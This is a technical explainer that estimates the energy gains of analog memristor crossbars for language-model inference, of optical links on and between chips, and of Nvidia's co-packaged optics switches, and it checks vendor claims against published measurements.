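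Shao and colleagues designed the machine for mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many sub-networks, or experts, and use only a few for each token. Batching saves less energy in such models, because different users need different experts. They found that in one model with 35 billion weights, serving 64 users at once instead of one reduced the weight traffic per token only threefold, whereas it would fall 64-fold in a model without experts. Digital multipliers have a further advantage in these models, because those next to a rarely used expert can also be used for a popular one, while the cells in an analog crossbar can only multiply by the weights they hold.

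Capacity is a problem for this design too. The model with 35 billion weights takes 25 chips of 400 square millimetres each. At the same density, another model in the study, with 397 billion weights, would take about 300 chips.

### What a language model could gain

We can estimate the gain for a whole model, including the KV cache. Suppose a machine keeps the 7 billion weights in analog flash, which uses 3.3 millijoules per token, and keeps the KV cache in the same kind of memory as an A100. We compare it with an A100 that also has 4-bit weights. Reading the full cache of 4,096 tokens, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes 225 millijoules per new token. In many recent models, several parts of the attention step share keys and values, so the table also includes a cache a quarter of that size.

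| Use | A100 alone | Weights in analog flash | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user, 100 tokens, small cache | 378 mJ | 4.7 mJ | 80× |
| One user, 4,096 tokens, small cache | 433 mJ | 60 mJ | 7× |
| One user, 4,096 tokens, full cache | 602 mJ | 228 mJ | 2.6× |
| 64 users, 4,096 tokens each, small cache | 72 mJ | 60 mJ | 1.2× |
| 64 users, 4,096 tokens each, full cache | 241 mJ | 228 mJ | 1.05× |

Batching explains most of the difference between the rows. It lets the GPU share each weight fetch among many users, but it doesn't help the crossbar, which has to convert its outputs again for every token. It also doesn't reduce cache reads, because each user has a separate cache. For a mixture-of-experts model that uses 7 billion weights per token, batching 64 users reduces weight traffic only threefold, so the gain in the fourth row would be about 3 instead of 1.2.

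These figures leave out idle power, on-chip memory and the transport of data between arrays. A crossbar would avoid some of the GPU's other energy use, such as multiplying padded zeros, but it would need extra energy for partial sums. The choice of analog chip hardly affects the gain for long texts. If the crossbars used 0.7 millijoules instead of 3.3, the gain in the second row would rise only from 7.3 to 7.6.

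Most published system models predict gains of similar size. Liu and colleagues' average is 4.2, and Shao and colleagues calculate that a system that uses GPUs for attention and ReRAM for the experts would produce tokens 1.25 to 4 times as fast for the smallest of their three models, and up to 10 times as fast for the larger ones. Their figures are for speed, however, and both designs use digital arithmetic or SRAM, so neither result is evidence that analog memristors are better.

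For data centres with many users, a one- to fourfold gain in the energy efficiency of the processors and their memory therefore seems realistic, though no measurement on a language model has confirmed it. If processors use 60 percent of a data centre's power, making them three times as efficient would make the whole data centre 1.7 times as efficient. A gain of ten times or more is plausible for a device with a single user and short texts, if the model fits on a few chips and tolerates their errors.

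## Light for communication on the processor itself

A memristor crossbar saves energy by leaving the weights in place, but the inputs and results still have to travel between arrays, chips and memories. Light can carry them. The best laboratory links would use between 0.2 and 1 picojoule per bit, nearly all of it at the two ends. A wire on a chip uses about 0.6 picojoules per bit for each centimetre, so light saves energy only over distances of roughly half a centimetre or more. Most signals on a processor travel much shorter distances.

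### From the laser to the detector

The light comes from a laser that shines continuously. Silicon emits light poorly, so engineers make the laser from other semiconductors and usually place it outside the chip. A fibre brings the light to a waveguide, a strip of silicon about half a micrometre wide surrounded by silicon oxide. The light stays in the strip because silicon has a much higher refractive index than the oxide (3.5 against 1.45).

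A modulator then writes the data onto the light. The most compact kind is a silicon ring a few micrometres across, right next to the waveguide. Vantrease, Schreiber and colleagues (2008) explain how it works in *Corona*. Some light leaks from the waveguide into the ring. If the ring's circumference is a whole number of wavelengths, the light builds up inside and cancels the light that would have continued along the waveguide. A small voltage changes the number of charges in the ring, which shifts the wavelength it blocks. This lets the circuit turn the light in the waveguide on and off billions of times a second.

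At the far end, a germanium detector absorbs the light and releases about one electron per photon. An amplifier converts this tiny current into the voltage that digital circuits need.

Each ring blocks only one narrow band of wavelengths, so a row of rings can write separate data streams onto different wavelengths in the same waveguide. Matching rings at the other end separate the streams. This is called wavelength-division multiplexing. *Co-Designed Silicon Photonics Chip I/O for Energy-Efficient Petascale Connectivity* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a design from Columbia University with 64 wavelengths in one fibre, each carrying 32 gigabits a second, for a total of 2 terabits a second.

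Light can save energy because the transmitter doesn't have to charge a wire. Wires of all sizes have a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre (Miller 2016, *Attojoule Optoelectronics for Low-Energy Information Processing and Communications*). An optical link only has to charge the detector, and a good detector has a capacitance of 0.017 picofarads, about a hundredth that of a centimetre of wire.

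### The energy used by each part

The table compares three links. *Single-chip microprocessor that communicates directly using light* (Sun, Wade and colleagues, 2015) reports measurements of a complete processor. *3D photonics for ultra-low energy, high bandwidth-density chip data links* (Daudlin, Rizzo and colleagues, 2023) reports measurements of the transmitters and receivers of a chip at Columbia, and estimates for the rest. Wang and colleagues calculated their figures from measurements of separate parts.

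| Part, in picojoules per bit | Sun and colleagues | Daudlin and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per wavelength | 2.5 Gb/s | 10 Gb/s | 32 Gb/s |
| Modulator and driver | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Detector and amplifier | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Keeping the rings tuned | 0.79 | 0.07 (best case) | 0.12, or 0.02 with insulated rings |
| Laser | 14.3 | 0.03–0.05 (estimate) | 0.17 |
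| Total | 15.6 | 0.22–0.24 | 0.43, or 0.34 with insulated rings |

The modulator, which puts the data onto the light, uses very little energy. The laser uses much more, because most of its energy never reaches the detector as light. In the design by Wang and colleagues, the receiver needs 0.0004 picojoules of light per bit. The laser has to emit 61 times as much, or 0.022 picojoules, because of losses in the couplers, rings and waveguides and the imperfect contrast between bright and dark. It turns only 15 percent of its electricity into light, so it uses 0.15 picojoules of electricity per bit. Temperature control of the light source adds the remaining 0.02 picojoules.

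The rings need heaters because their resonance shifts with temperature and varies slightly from ring to ring due to manufacturing differences. In the chip by Sun and colleagues, a small detector at each modulator measures how much light is in the ring, and a controller adjusts a heater to keep the ring matched to the laser's wavelength. The team varied the processor's load to change its temperature by about 8 degrees. The link transferred 2.5 terabits without an error while the controller was on, but errors appeared when it was turned off. The heater used 1.5 milliwatts. This power doesn't depend on the data rate, so a link four times as fast would need a quarter of the heating energy per bit. Wang and colleagues cut the heating power fivefold by etching away the silicon under the rings so that less heat escapes.

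All these totals assume that the link is always busy. A wire uses little energy when idle, but an optical link's laser, heaters and amplifiers keep running. In the best version of Wang and colleagues' design, these parts account for 0.30 of the 0.34 picojoules per bit. If the link carried data only a tenth of the time and these parts stayed on, each bit would use about 3 picojoules.

The Columbia figures also leave out the timing circuits that the receiver needs to detect when each bit begins. Wang and colleagues estimate that these circuits use another 0.3 to 0.6 picojoules per bit.

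### The distance at which light wins

The energy needed to send a bit through a wire on a chip is proportional to the wire's length. Charging a capacitance C to a voltage V, or discharging it, dissipates ½CV². In random data, on average half the bits differ from the one before, so the mean energy is ¼CV² per bit. At 2 picofarads per centimetre and 0.8 volts, that is 0.32 picojoules per centimetre. Long wires also need amplifiers, called repeaters. Including these, Miller gives a total of 0.6 picojoules per bit for 10 millimetres, based on a projection for chips of 2017.

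Let w be the wire's energy per centimetre and E the energy that the optical link uses at its ends. The wire uses w · L over a length L, so the two are equal at

L = E / w.

The optical link uses 0.34 picojoules and the wire uses 0.6 picojoules per centimetre, so the break-even distance is 5.7 millimetres. The next table gives the break-even distances for the other links. The last column assumes wires that signal at a much lower voltage and use 0.1 picojoules per centimetre, a figure from *Device Considerations for Nanophotonic CMOS Global Interconnects* (Manipatruni, Lipson and Young, 2012).

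| Optical link | Energy at the ends | Break-even, ordinary wires | Break-even, low-voltage wires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daudlin and colleagues, with estimates | 0.22–0.24 pJ | 4 mm | 22–24 mm |
| Wang and colleagues, insulated rings | 0.34 pJ | 6 mm | 34 mm |
| The same with timing circuits | 0.64–0.94 pJ | 11–16 mm | 64–94 mm |
| Sun and colleagues | 15.6 pJ | 26 cm | 1.6 m |

The largest chips that factories can print measure about 26 by 33 millimetres. Light could therefore save energy on connections that cross much of such a chip, if those connections are busy and would otherwise use ordinary wires. It can't save energy on the short connections that make up most of a processor's wiring. Miller cites an estimate that charging a wire only three transistor widths long already takes as much energy as switching a transistor. Much of the energy that processors spend on communication goes into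 such short wires.

Published comparisons are more favourable to light for links between chips in the same package. *3D Electronic-Photonic Heterogenous Interconnect Platforms Enabling Energy-Efficient Scalable Architectures* (Samanta, Lee and colleagues, 2025) models links at 8 gigabits a second on an interposer, a slab of silicon that connects several chips. The optical link did better beyond 15.1 millimetres. Including the circuits that clean up a distorted electrical signal reduced that break-even distance to 2.5 millimetres. But the paper's list of parameters includes no heating for the optical link, and it assumes a laser efficiency of 30 percent, twice the figure of Wang and colleagues. Real electrical links also use little energy at this range. *Link Quality Aware Pathfinding for Chiplet Interconnects* (2026) cites recent ones, made with a 3-nanometre process, that use 0.29 to 0.52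 picojoules per bit, about what the Columbia design would use without its timing circuits.

Across a room, light wins easily. A fibre loses less light in a kilometre than a silicon waveguide does in a centimetre, so an optical link needs almost the same energy for 10 metres as for 10 centimetres. Copper has the opposite problem. Its resistance weakens a signal and smears each bit into the next, and this limits the data rate of simple on-off signalling to about

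B = B₀ · A / L²,

where A is the cross-section of the wiring, L its length, and B₀ between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ bits a second, according to Miller. Copper with a cross-section of one square millimetre could carry 1 to 11 terabits a second over 3 centimetres, but only 0.1 to 1.1 gigabits over 3 metres. Engineers can exceed this limit with more elaborate signals, but the circuits for them use energy. Miller puts electrical links that leave the chip at 1 to 20 picojoules per bit. Even an optical link that uses a whole picojoule can beat most of that range.

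### Corona, a simulated processor with an optical network

HP Labs began studying optical networks for processors in 2007, several years before the company planned The Machine. Its design, Corona, was a stack of chips with 256 processor cores in 64 groups, based on the technology expected in 2017. HP simulated Corona but never built it.

Light was to carry all traffic between the groups and between the stack and its memory. Each group received messages on its own channel of 256 wavelengths, spread over four waveguides that passed all the other groups. To send a message, a group switched the rings it had on the receiver's channel. Each channel had a token, a circulating pulse of light, and a group could send on that channel only after removing the token from its waveguide. The network could carry 20 terabytes a second, and the optical links to memory could carry another 10.

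Vantrease and colleagues compared Corona with a processor that had an electrical network and electrical memory links. Corona was 2 to 6 times as fast on many programs that use memory heavily. Four of the eleven standard test programs had little to gain because neither memory nor the network limited them. On average over the standard programs, the optical memory links gave a speedup of 1.8, and the optical network gave a further 1.44. The optical network used a constant 26 watts. The electrical networks needed 100 watts or more for the most demanding programs, but less than 26 watts for programs that rarely used memory.

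The memory comparison used a baseline that proved much too low. Vantrease and colleagues assumed, from the industry's roadmap, that electrical links could deliver 0.96 terabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 reached twice that in 2020, and a Rubin GPU now reads 19.2 terabytes a second, almost double what Corona would have achieved with light. Memory makers reached these speeds by running thousands of short wires between the processor and memory stacks beside it. The energy comparison was also uneven. The team expected future optical links to use 0.078 picojoules per bit and electrical links to use 2, but it took the electrical figure from a circuit published in 2007. Even the best optical links in the table above use about three times as much energy as the team expected.

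The power needed to keep Corona's rings in tune would also have been a serious problem. Corona needed about 1.1 million rings. In Wang and colleagues' design, heating a modulator ring to keep it in tune takes 0.37 milliwatts on average, even with insulation. At that rate, heating Corona's rings would take about 400 watts, ten times the 39 watts that HP estimated for the whole optical system.

Vantrease, Schreiber and colleagues looked back at their project in *RETROSPECTIVE* (2023). They had been right that optical links would become important in large computers, but these links run between racks rather than on the processor. They concluded they had been too optimistic about how soon optical parts would be ready and "perhaps too pessimistic about electrical alternatives".

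### The 2015 processor that reached its memory by light

Researchers from MIT, Berkeley and the University of Colorado built a processor with optical links. It had two cores, 70 million transistors and 850 optical parts on a chip of 3 by 6 millimetres. They made all the optical parts from materials that an ordinary 45-nanometre chip factory already used, then etched away the silicon beneath them to keep light from leaking out.

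The processor used light to exchange data with one megabyte of memory on a second, identical chip, at 2.5 gigabits a second in each direction. Its cores did not use light to communicate with each other. The processor ran several programs with this memory, including one that drew a teapot. It also ran the Linux operating system, but Linux didn't fit into one megabyte, so the processor used memory connected electrically.

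The chip ran much slower with the optical memory, at 31 megahertz, than with electrical memory, at up to 1,650 megahertz. The designers had tied the processor's clock to the speed of the link to simplify their work, so the slowdown was not a limit of optics. The experiment tested whether the parts worked together and did not show a gain in speed.

The universities announced a gain in bandwidth density. CITRIS's *Engineers demo first processor that uses light for ultrafast communications*, a press release from a University of California institute, gives 300 gigabits per second per square millimetre, 10 to 50 times as much as packaged electrical processors of the time. It also calls the links energy-efficient at 1.3 picojoules per bit, but that figure excludes the laser. Sun and colleagues report 15.6 picojoules per bit with the laser included. Even this excludes the optical amplifiers they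 had to add because the couplers between fibre and chip lost more than half the light. The same chip had better couplers that would have made the amplifiers unnecessary, but they had included these only as test parts.

### Lightelligence's optical network-on-chip

The company Lightelligence came closest to Corona's idea with Hummingbird, an AI processor announced in July 2023 whose 64 cores exchange data by light. *Lightelligence Reports ‘World’s First’ Optical Network-on-Chip Processor* (Hertz, 2023) describes an electronic chip stacked on an optical one, with 64 transmitters and 512 receivers. Each core can broadcast its data to the others. Lightelligence presented Hummingbird as a product in the form of a card for standard servers, and planned the first demonstrations for that August.

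Lightelligence claimed that its product used less than 1 picojoule per bit and had lower delay and power than any other product, but it gave no performance figures and no measured electrical baseline. In an electrical network with 64 cores in a square grid, an average message makes about five hops. FlooNoC, an open-source electrical network, uses 0.02 picojoules per bit for each hop, or about 0.1 for five. If the hops were 3 millimetres long and the wires used as much energy as Miller's, the total would be roughly 0.9 picojoules per bit. Lightelligence's figure is therefore no evidence that light saves energy for messages between two cores. Light is better suited to broadcasting, because an electrical network has to pass the same data on 63 times to reach every core.

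Light also has only a small advantage in delay at this scale. It travels through a silicon waveguide at about a third of its speed in a vacuum, and signals on long chip wires reach at most about a fifth. Converting the signal to light and back takes up some of the time saved.

Hummingbird, Corona and the 2015 processor do their arithmetic with ordinary transistors. Calculating with light is a different technology. For example, the brightness of a beam can represent a number, and a partly transparent component can multiply it by a weight. Such machines can multiply matrices very fast, but they share problems with memristor crossbars, including noise and the overhead of converting between analog and digital signals. Reports often confuse optical communication with optical computing. Hertz Foundation's *Light-Speed Computing* (2016), for example, describes the 2015 chip as proof of fast "photonic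 computing", although the chip did no calculations with light. A speed record for an optical multiplier is not evidence that optical links save energy, and using such links does not make the arithmetic itself more efficient.

### Ram's hundredfold estimate

Rajeev Ram, who led MIT's part of the 2015 project, made the best-known claim about the energy savings. He told the Hertz Foundation that sending data by light could take about a hundredth of the energy. The estimate came from simulations and was for communication between chips.

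The chip itself did not show such a gain, since it used 15.6 picojoules per bit, near the upper end of Miller's range for electrical links. The later Columbia design, with timing circuits, would use 0.64 to 0.94 picojoules, 9 to 13 times less than the 8 picojoules used by an electrical link between GPUs in 2020. A hundredfold gain over that link would require 0.08 picojoules, about the level HP had hoped to reach with Corona. Miller thinks even 0.01 picojoules is possible for distances from a centimetre to 10 metres. His design would need tiny detectors that work almost without amplifiers, and it would use the precise timing of light to avoid most timing circuits.

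Even a hundredfold gain would apply to only a small part of a processor's energy. The 62.7 percent that Samanta and colleagues cite for data movement includes much more than the links between chips. When an A100 served small batches, off-chip memory took about a third of the energy, and the DRAM and its connection accounted for only 4.6 of that memory's 13.1 picojoules per bit. If we generously count all 4.6 as communication that light could replace, that communication takes 12 percent of the GPU's energy. Cutting it a hundredfold would make the GPU 1.13 times as efficient. Using light for links to other GPUs would save more, depending on how much data the GPUs exchange.

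Ram also described the gain as a hundred times more data for the same power. This may be more useful, since it would let designers place memory farther away or connect more chips, both of which take too much power with copper.

### Recent laboratory results and what still stands in the way

The chip that Daudlin and colleagues described in *Nature Photonics* in March 2025 is among the best so far. The Lightwave Research Group's *Columbia Engineering Highlights Our New Nature Photonics Paper* (2025) repeats the headline figure of 0.12 picojoules per bit. This figure adds the results of separate transmitter and receiver tests, and excludes the laser and heating. When the team connected two chips by fibre, they ran the modulators at 1.5 volts instead of 1, which by their formula raises the transmitter's energy use from 0.05 to 0.11 picojoules per bit. The two chips also shared an electrical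 clock, so they didn't have to recover the timing from the light.

The low energy comes partly from sending data slowly on each channel. A faster receiver picks up more noise, and its larger transistors make the problem worse, so the team used 80 channels at only 10 gigabits a second each. Receivers for fast channels use far more energy per bit. *A 3D-integrated BiCMOS-silicon photonics high-speed receiver realized using micro-transfer printing* (2025) reports 0.51 picojoules per bit at 224 gigabits a second, the lowest of the seven designs it compares. The others need 0.98 to 2.2. The drawback of slow channels is that a link needs more of them, each with its own rings and wavelength.

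A waveguide can't be much narrower than the wavelength of its light, while wires can be only nanometres wide (*The physics of optical computing*, 2023). Manipatruni and colleagues calculated that to carry more data than dense wiring of the same width, a waveguide would need about eight wavelengths, each carrying 40 gigabits a second. In Daudlin and colleagues' chip, each transmitter or receiver takes up about 2,000 square micrometres, which is too much for connections between small circuits.

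Light sources with many wavelengths are another difficulty. A comb laser can produce dozens of evenly spaced wavelengths at once, and Wang and colleagues used one to send data over ten wavelengths. They had to test the wavelengths one at a time, with optical amplifiers, so the complete 64-wavelength link remains a design. In 2023 Vantrease and colleagues still considered 64 wavelengths in one fibre "a long way" from practical use.

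Temperature also limits where designers can put the optical parts. Stacking them under a processor shortens the connecting wires, but the processor's heat then disturbs the rings. A stack is also harder to cool than chips placed side by side, which is why most data-centre processors use the side-by-side arrangement.

Attaching the fibres is hard because a slight misalignment loses much of the light. Sun and colleagues positioned theirs by hand for their experiment, which would not be practical in a factory. Vantrease and colleagues say fibre attachment is a major reason nobody had made an optical interposer as large as Corona's by 2023. Lightmatter, a start-up, presented an optical interposer for AI chips at the Hot Chips conference in 2025. Samanta and colleagues expect large interposers to be costly and hard to scale, and propose smaller optical chips that manufacturers could test separately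 and then stack.

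## Nvidia's optical switches and the links between AI chips

Light already carries most of the traffic between racks in AI data centres, because copper cables reach only about two metres at today's speeds. In 2026 Nvidia began shipping switches that convert signals to light right beside the switch chip instead of at the front panel. This makes each optical link roughly three to five times as efficient. But the network uses only about 9 percent of an AI cluster's power, so the cluster's total power falls by 2 to 4 percent. Nvidia also plans optical links that would let GPUs in different racks work as one. The main benefit of those links is longer reach rather than energy savings.

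### From the front panel to the chip's package

A switch passes data between its ports, and the chips at its centre work with electrical signals. In most switches, each fibre ends in a pluggable module in a socket on the front panel. The module uses a laser, modulators and detectors to convert between electrical signals and light.

The signal travels 15 to 30 centimetres from the switch chip to the module, according to Patel, Nishball and Xie (2026) in *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*. At 200 gigabits a second per channel, it can lose up to 22 decibels on the way, according to Nvidia's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency*. At that loss, less than a hundredth of the signal's power arrives. The switch chip therefore needs strong driver circuits, and each module needs a digital signal processor (DSP) to clean up the signal. In a module for 800 gigabits a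 second, the DSP uses 6 to 7 of the roughly 16 watts.

Co-packaged optics (CPO) puts the modulators and detectors in the same package as the switch chip. This shortens the electrical path to millimetres and cuts the loss to about 4 decibels, so 40 percent of the power arrives. The link can therefore work without the DSP and with weaker drivers. Nvidia advertises 63 times better signal integrity, which is the ratio of the two losses. The lasers stay outside the package in removable modules because they fail more often than the other parts. According to slides by Shainer (2025), Nvidia's senior vice president for networking, the company modulates the light with silicon rings, as the laboratory links in the previous section do.

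Linear pluggable optics are a halfway solution that keeps the module at the front panel but leaves out the DSP. APNIC's *Co-Packaged Optics* (2025) reports that Andy Bechtolsheim, a co-founder of the switch maker Arista, prefers them to CPO. Patel and colleagues estimate that linear pluggable optics would cut a large cluster's network power by 16 percent, compared with 23 percent for CPO. Buyers could therefore get more than two thirds of CPO's saving and still replace a faulty module by hand, though few have chosen this option so far.

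### From announcement to the first large cluster

Nvidia announced two families of CPO switches on 18 March 2025. Quantum-X Photonics uses InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, and Spectrum-X Photonics uses Ethernet, the standard in most data centres. Nvidia planned to start selling the InfiniBand switches in early 2026 and the Ethernet switches in the second half of that year.

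Press reports disagree about when production of the Ethernet switches began. On 31 May 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced that its Vera Rubin computing platform was ramping into full production and that the Spectrum-X switches were "now in production". Photonics Online's *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Gen CPO Prototype With Optics On Silicon Interposer* dates full production of the switches to the same announcement. But Asianet Newsable reports that in June Shainer said only that Nvidia had begun supplying them to selected partners and would expand capacity in the second half of the year. World Journal's *Nvidia乙太網路交換器量產 開啟AI矽光時代* reports that in August Nvidia announced on its social media account that the switches were in full production and shipping.

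The first large cluster uses the InfiniBand switches. Lambda, which rents out GPUs, described the project in March 2026 and announced on 16 November that CPO switches were connecting more than 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs at its campus in Quebec. *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the cluster runs production workloads and that the companies call it the first of its size to do so.

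Broadcom, Nvidia's main competitor in switch chips, had a CPO switch in production before Nvidia did. Its Bailly device handles 51.2 terabits a second, and Micas Networks began volume production of a switch based on it in 2025, according to Converge Digest's *Micas hits 4 million link flap free hours in testing*. The research firm TrendForce still described Broadcom's shipments as limited in July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*.

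TrendForce expects shortages of optical engines (the units that convert signals between electrical and optical form), silicon photonics factory capacity, and advanced packaging to slow both Nvidia and Broadcom. AI processors need the same packaging lines, according to 鉅亨網's *TrendForce：輝達、博通CPO開始量產 三關鍵成瓶頸*.

Lasers are scarce as well. Manufacturers make them from indium phosphide on wafers 2 to 4 inches across, whereas silicon chips come from 12-inch wafers. Nvidia's CPO switches need only a quarter as many lasers per port, but those lasers must be more powerful and are harder to make, according to 莊's *光通訊成AI新瓶頸！Lumentum：這一「半導體材料」短缺恐比記憶體更嚴重*. In March 2026, Nvidia invested $2 billion each in Lumentum and Coherent, the two largest suppliers.

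Lumentum's chief executive said in October that the company had sold its output through early 2029, would fall 30 percent short of demand for some products through 2028, and would need three to five years to build new capacity (Asianet Newsable's *LITE, COHR, AAOI, POET Rise Overnight After Lumentum CEO Says Optical Parts*). Lumentum benefits when investors believe this. The research firm LightCounting had predicted in April that the shortage of optical modules would ease by the end of 2026, and Coherent is expanding faster than planned. Still, *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom* (Uko, 2026) found that indium phosphide supplies were tightly constrained in late November.

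### Five times the efficiency of what?

Nvidia's claim of five times better network power efficiency refers to the optics of a single port. The table compares it with earlier claims and with figures from other companies.

| Who gives the figures | Pluggable modules | Co-packaged optics | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, March 2025 | "traditional methods" | no figure | 3.5× |
| Nvidia, later article | 30 W per interface | 9 W | 3.3× |
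| Nvidia, 2026 | 25 W per port of 1.6 Tb/s | 5 W | 5× |
| Patel and colleagues, estimate for Nvidia's InfiniBand switch | 16–17 W per 800 Gb/s | 4–5 W | 3.7× |
| Meta, test of Broadcom's switch | 15 W per 800 Gb/s | 5.4 W | 2.8× |
| Lambda, whole InfiniBand switch | 7.0 kW | 3.95 kW | 1.8× |

Nvidia made its first claim without naming a baseline or giving benchmarks, as Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia unveils silicon photonics networking switches to reduce data center power consumption* noted at the time. In January 2026 Nvidia promised a fivefold reduction in power per 1.6-terabit-a-second port, and its product page now gives the drop as from 25 to 5 watts, or from about 16 to 3 picojoules per bit. These are still Nvidia's own figures, and Meta's test of the rival product shows a smaller gain. Even 3 picojoules is several times the 0.64 to 0.94 estimated for the Columbia design including its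 timing circuits, so CPO has room to improve.

The gain shrinks to a factor of 1.8 for a whole switch because the switch chips also use power. Lambda's *Unbox one of NVIDIA's first co-packaged optics switches with us* puts the saving at 3.05 kilowatts per switch, which is more than the optics alone would save. ServerNews' *NVIDIA разработала CPO-коммутатор Quantum-X InfiniBand Photonics Q3450-LD со 144 портами 800G* quotes a Lambda engineer as saying that an ordinary switch of this size needs 72 modules of about 25 watts each. Together the modules use 1.8 kilowatts, so a fivefold cut would save about 1.4. Lower-power drivers and liquid cooling in place of fans may account for some of the rest. The switch power totals behind Lambda's figure may also be maximum ratings rather than measurements, since Lambda doesn't specify.

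Pluggable modules will also improve. In October 2026 Nvidia and Cisco announced a new one with four times the bandwidth in the same space and about 1.3 times the power efficiency of current ones (Investing News Network's *NVIDIA and Cisco Introduce New Pluggable Optics Form Factor*). Today's fivefold advantage in power efficiency would be less than fourfold against such modules. Nvidia evidently expects both kinds of optics to sell, because it offers its newest Ethernet switch chip, Spectrum-6, with either.

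### Ten times longer between failures

Nvidia's reliability claim has changed more than once. In 2025 the company promised ten times better "network resiliency". By August 2026 it was claiming a ten times longer mean time between incidents, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production With 4x Fewer Lasers*, and in November it claimed up to 15 times higher reliability. Nvidia's technical article attributes the tenfold gain to having fewer optical parts that can fail, which suggests that Nvidia calculated the figure rather than counting failures.

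Lambda's tests of Nvidia's photonics switches are inconclusive. Photonics Online's *Lambda Announces World's First Large-Scale CPO Deployment Of NVIDIA Photonics Switches*, a press release, reports the same throughput as with pluggable modules and 3.8 to 10.1 percent lower latency. The optics ran at a median of 36 °C instead of 51 °C, which should help them last longer, but the release gives no failure rates. EconoTimes' *Lambda cuts network delays in AI cluster tests, Nvidia says* (2026) notes that Nvidia's account of the tests also omits their dates, their duration and the absolute delays.

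The best evidence on reliability comes from Meta, which ran 15 of Broadcom's CPO switches in a laboratory for about 11 months. Patel and colleagues report a mean time between failures of 2.6 million hours per port, which is 2.6 to 5 times the 0.5 to 1 million hours for pluggable modules. The test covered 15 million port-hours, which implies only about six failures, so the true value could easily be half or twice as large. By March 2026 Meta had collected more than 50 million device-hours on newer systems. Converge Digest's *Optica Executive Forum* (2026) reports that these were also more reliable than pluggable modules, though Meta's Drew Alduino cautioned that the data were still evolving.

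A threefold or fivefold improvement would be worth a lot to the owner of a large cluster. Lambda estimates that a data centre with 128,000 GPUs needs about 655,000 pluggable modules. Meta's overall figure for one common type is one failure per 550,000 hours of operation. At that rate, about 29 of the data centre's modules would fail every day. At one failure per 2.6 million hours, about six would. A single interrupted link can stall thousands of GPUs during training, so even a few failures can waste a lot of computing time.

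However, failures inside a CPO switch are harder to repair. A technician can replace a pluggable module in minutes, but a broken optical engine may put a whole switch out of service, which for Broadcom's switch means losing 64 ports of 800 gigabits a second. Alduino also told an earlier audience that "whether the link stays up", as Converge Digest quoted him, is a more important measure than failed parts, because errors in control software can interrupt a link whose hardware is intact.

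### What the whole cluster saves

If the network takes 10 percent of a cluster's power, making the entire network five times as efficient would cut that to 2 percent and save 8 percent of the cluster's power. CPO saves less because it improves only the optical links and leaves most of the switch chips' power use unchanged.

Patel and colleagues modelled a cluster of 200,000 GPUs in Nvidia's GB300 racks, connected by three layers of switches. The cluster would draw 435 megawatts. The network would use 9 percent of that, and the pluggable modules would use 17 megawatts, or 4 percent. Cutting the modules' power fivefold would save about 3 percent of the cluster's power. But some modules remain and the new switches need power for their own optics, so in the full model co-packaged optics (CPO) saves 23 percent of the network's power and 2 percent of the cluster's.

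The saving doubles if the operator can also remove a layer of switches. A network with L layers of switches, each with k ports, can connect at most

N = 2 · (k/2)^L

A network with L layers of k-port switches can connect up to 2(k/2)^L GPUs at full speed, and it needs (2L − 1)/k switches per GPU. With 144-port switches, two layers can connect 10,368 GPUs, about the size of Lambda's cluster, using 216 switches. A larger cluster of these switches needs a third layer, which takes two thirds more switches per GPU. Nvidia's largest CPO switch has 512 ports, enough to connect 131,072 GPUs in two layers. Patel and colleagues estimate that moving to CPO and two layers saves 48 percent of the network's power and 4 percent of the cluster's. Some of this saving comes from the number of ports rather than from CPO, and Nvidia's ordinary InfiniBand switch also has 144 ports.

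Lambda presents the gain more favourably, calculating that the 216 switches free 658 kilowatts, enough for 470 more GPUs at 1,400 watts each. But each GPU also needs power for its share of the other equipment. In the model by Patel and colleagues, a cluster uses nearly 2,200 watts per GPU, so 658 kilowatts would supply only about 300 more GPUs, an increase of 3 percent.

Networks use a larger share of the power in AI clusters than they did in older data centres. At a conference panel in 2023, speakers asked why anyone should worry about optical modules when networking used 2 to 3 percent of the power of cloud data centres (LightCounting's *Our industry is at a crossroads* (2023)). Even that share is a lot of electricity at a very large site. Meta is designing its Hyperion campus in Louisiana for more than 5 gigawatts, and 2 percent of 5 gigawatts is 100 megawatts.

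The cost savings are similar. Patel and colleagues put the optical engines and lasers for one InfiniBand switch at $35,000 to $40,000, about half the price of the modules they replace. But if Nvidia adds its usual margin, the buyer pays $80,000 to $90,000, which is more than the $72,000 for generic modules. Compared with Nvidia's expensive modules, CPO lowers the cost of a cluster by 3 percent, or by up to 7 percent with two layers. Buyers also worry about losing bargaining power, because many suppliers make pluggable modules and few make switches. For these reasons, Patel and colleagues expected large cloud companies to adopt the first CPO switches slowly.

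### Copper inside the rack, light between racks

These switches all belong to the scale-out network, which joins separate groups of GPUs. Within a group, the scale-up network lets GPUs use each other's memory and work almost as one processor. Nvidia's version, NVLink, gives each Blackwell GPU 7.2 terabits a second in each direction, nine times as much as its scale-out link, and Rubin doubles NVLink's bandwidth. NVLink runs entirely on copper, so a group must fit in one rack, which now holds 72 GPUs.

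In June 2026 Shainer said Nvidia's policy is to use copper wherever it can. He said in udn's *研發走向量產！輝達結盟台積電布局CPO交換器 下半年產能點火* that this is because copper is cheap, very reliable and uses little power. Alduino also calls copper the "gold standard". Within a rack, converting signals to light and back would only use more energy.

Carrying a Blackwell GPU's NVLink traffic with pluggable modules would take 4.5 ports' worth of optics at each end of the link. At Nvidia's figure of 25 watts per port, the two ends together would use 225 watts, or 16 percent of the GPU's own 1,400 watts. With CPO, they would use 45 watts, or 3 percent. CPO could therefore keep the power use of optical scale-up links acceptable, even though they wouldn't save energy compared with a short copper cable.

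In return, operators could build larger groups. Patel and colleagues attribute very large gains in throughput to the step from 8 to 72 GPUs per group, because a bigger group has more memory and bandwidth to share and can exchange data in ways that are too slow on the scale-out network. Nobody has yet shown how much of these gains would repeat in a group of a thousand GPUs. That will depend on the model and on how much its parts need to communicate, which also matters for the size of training runs.

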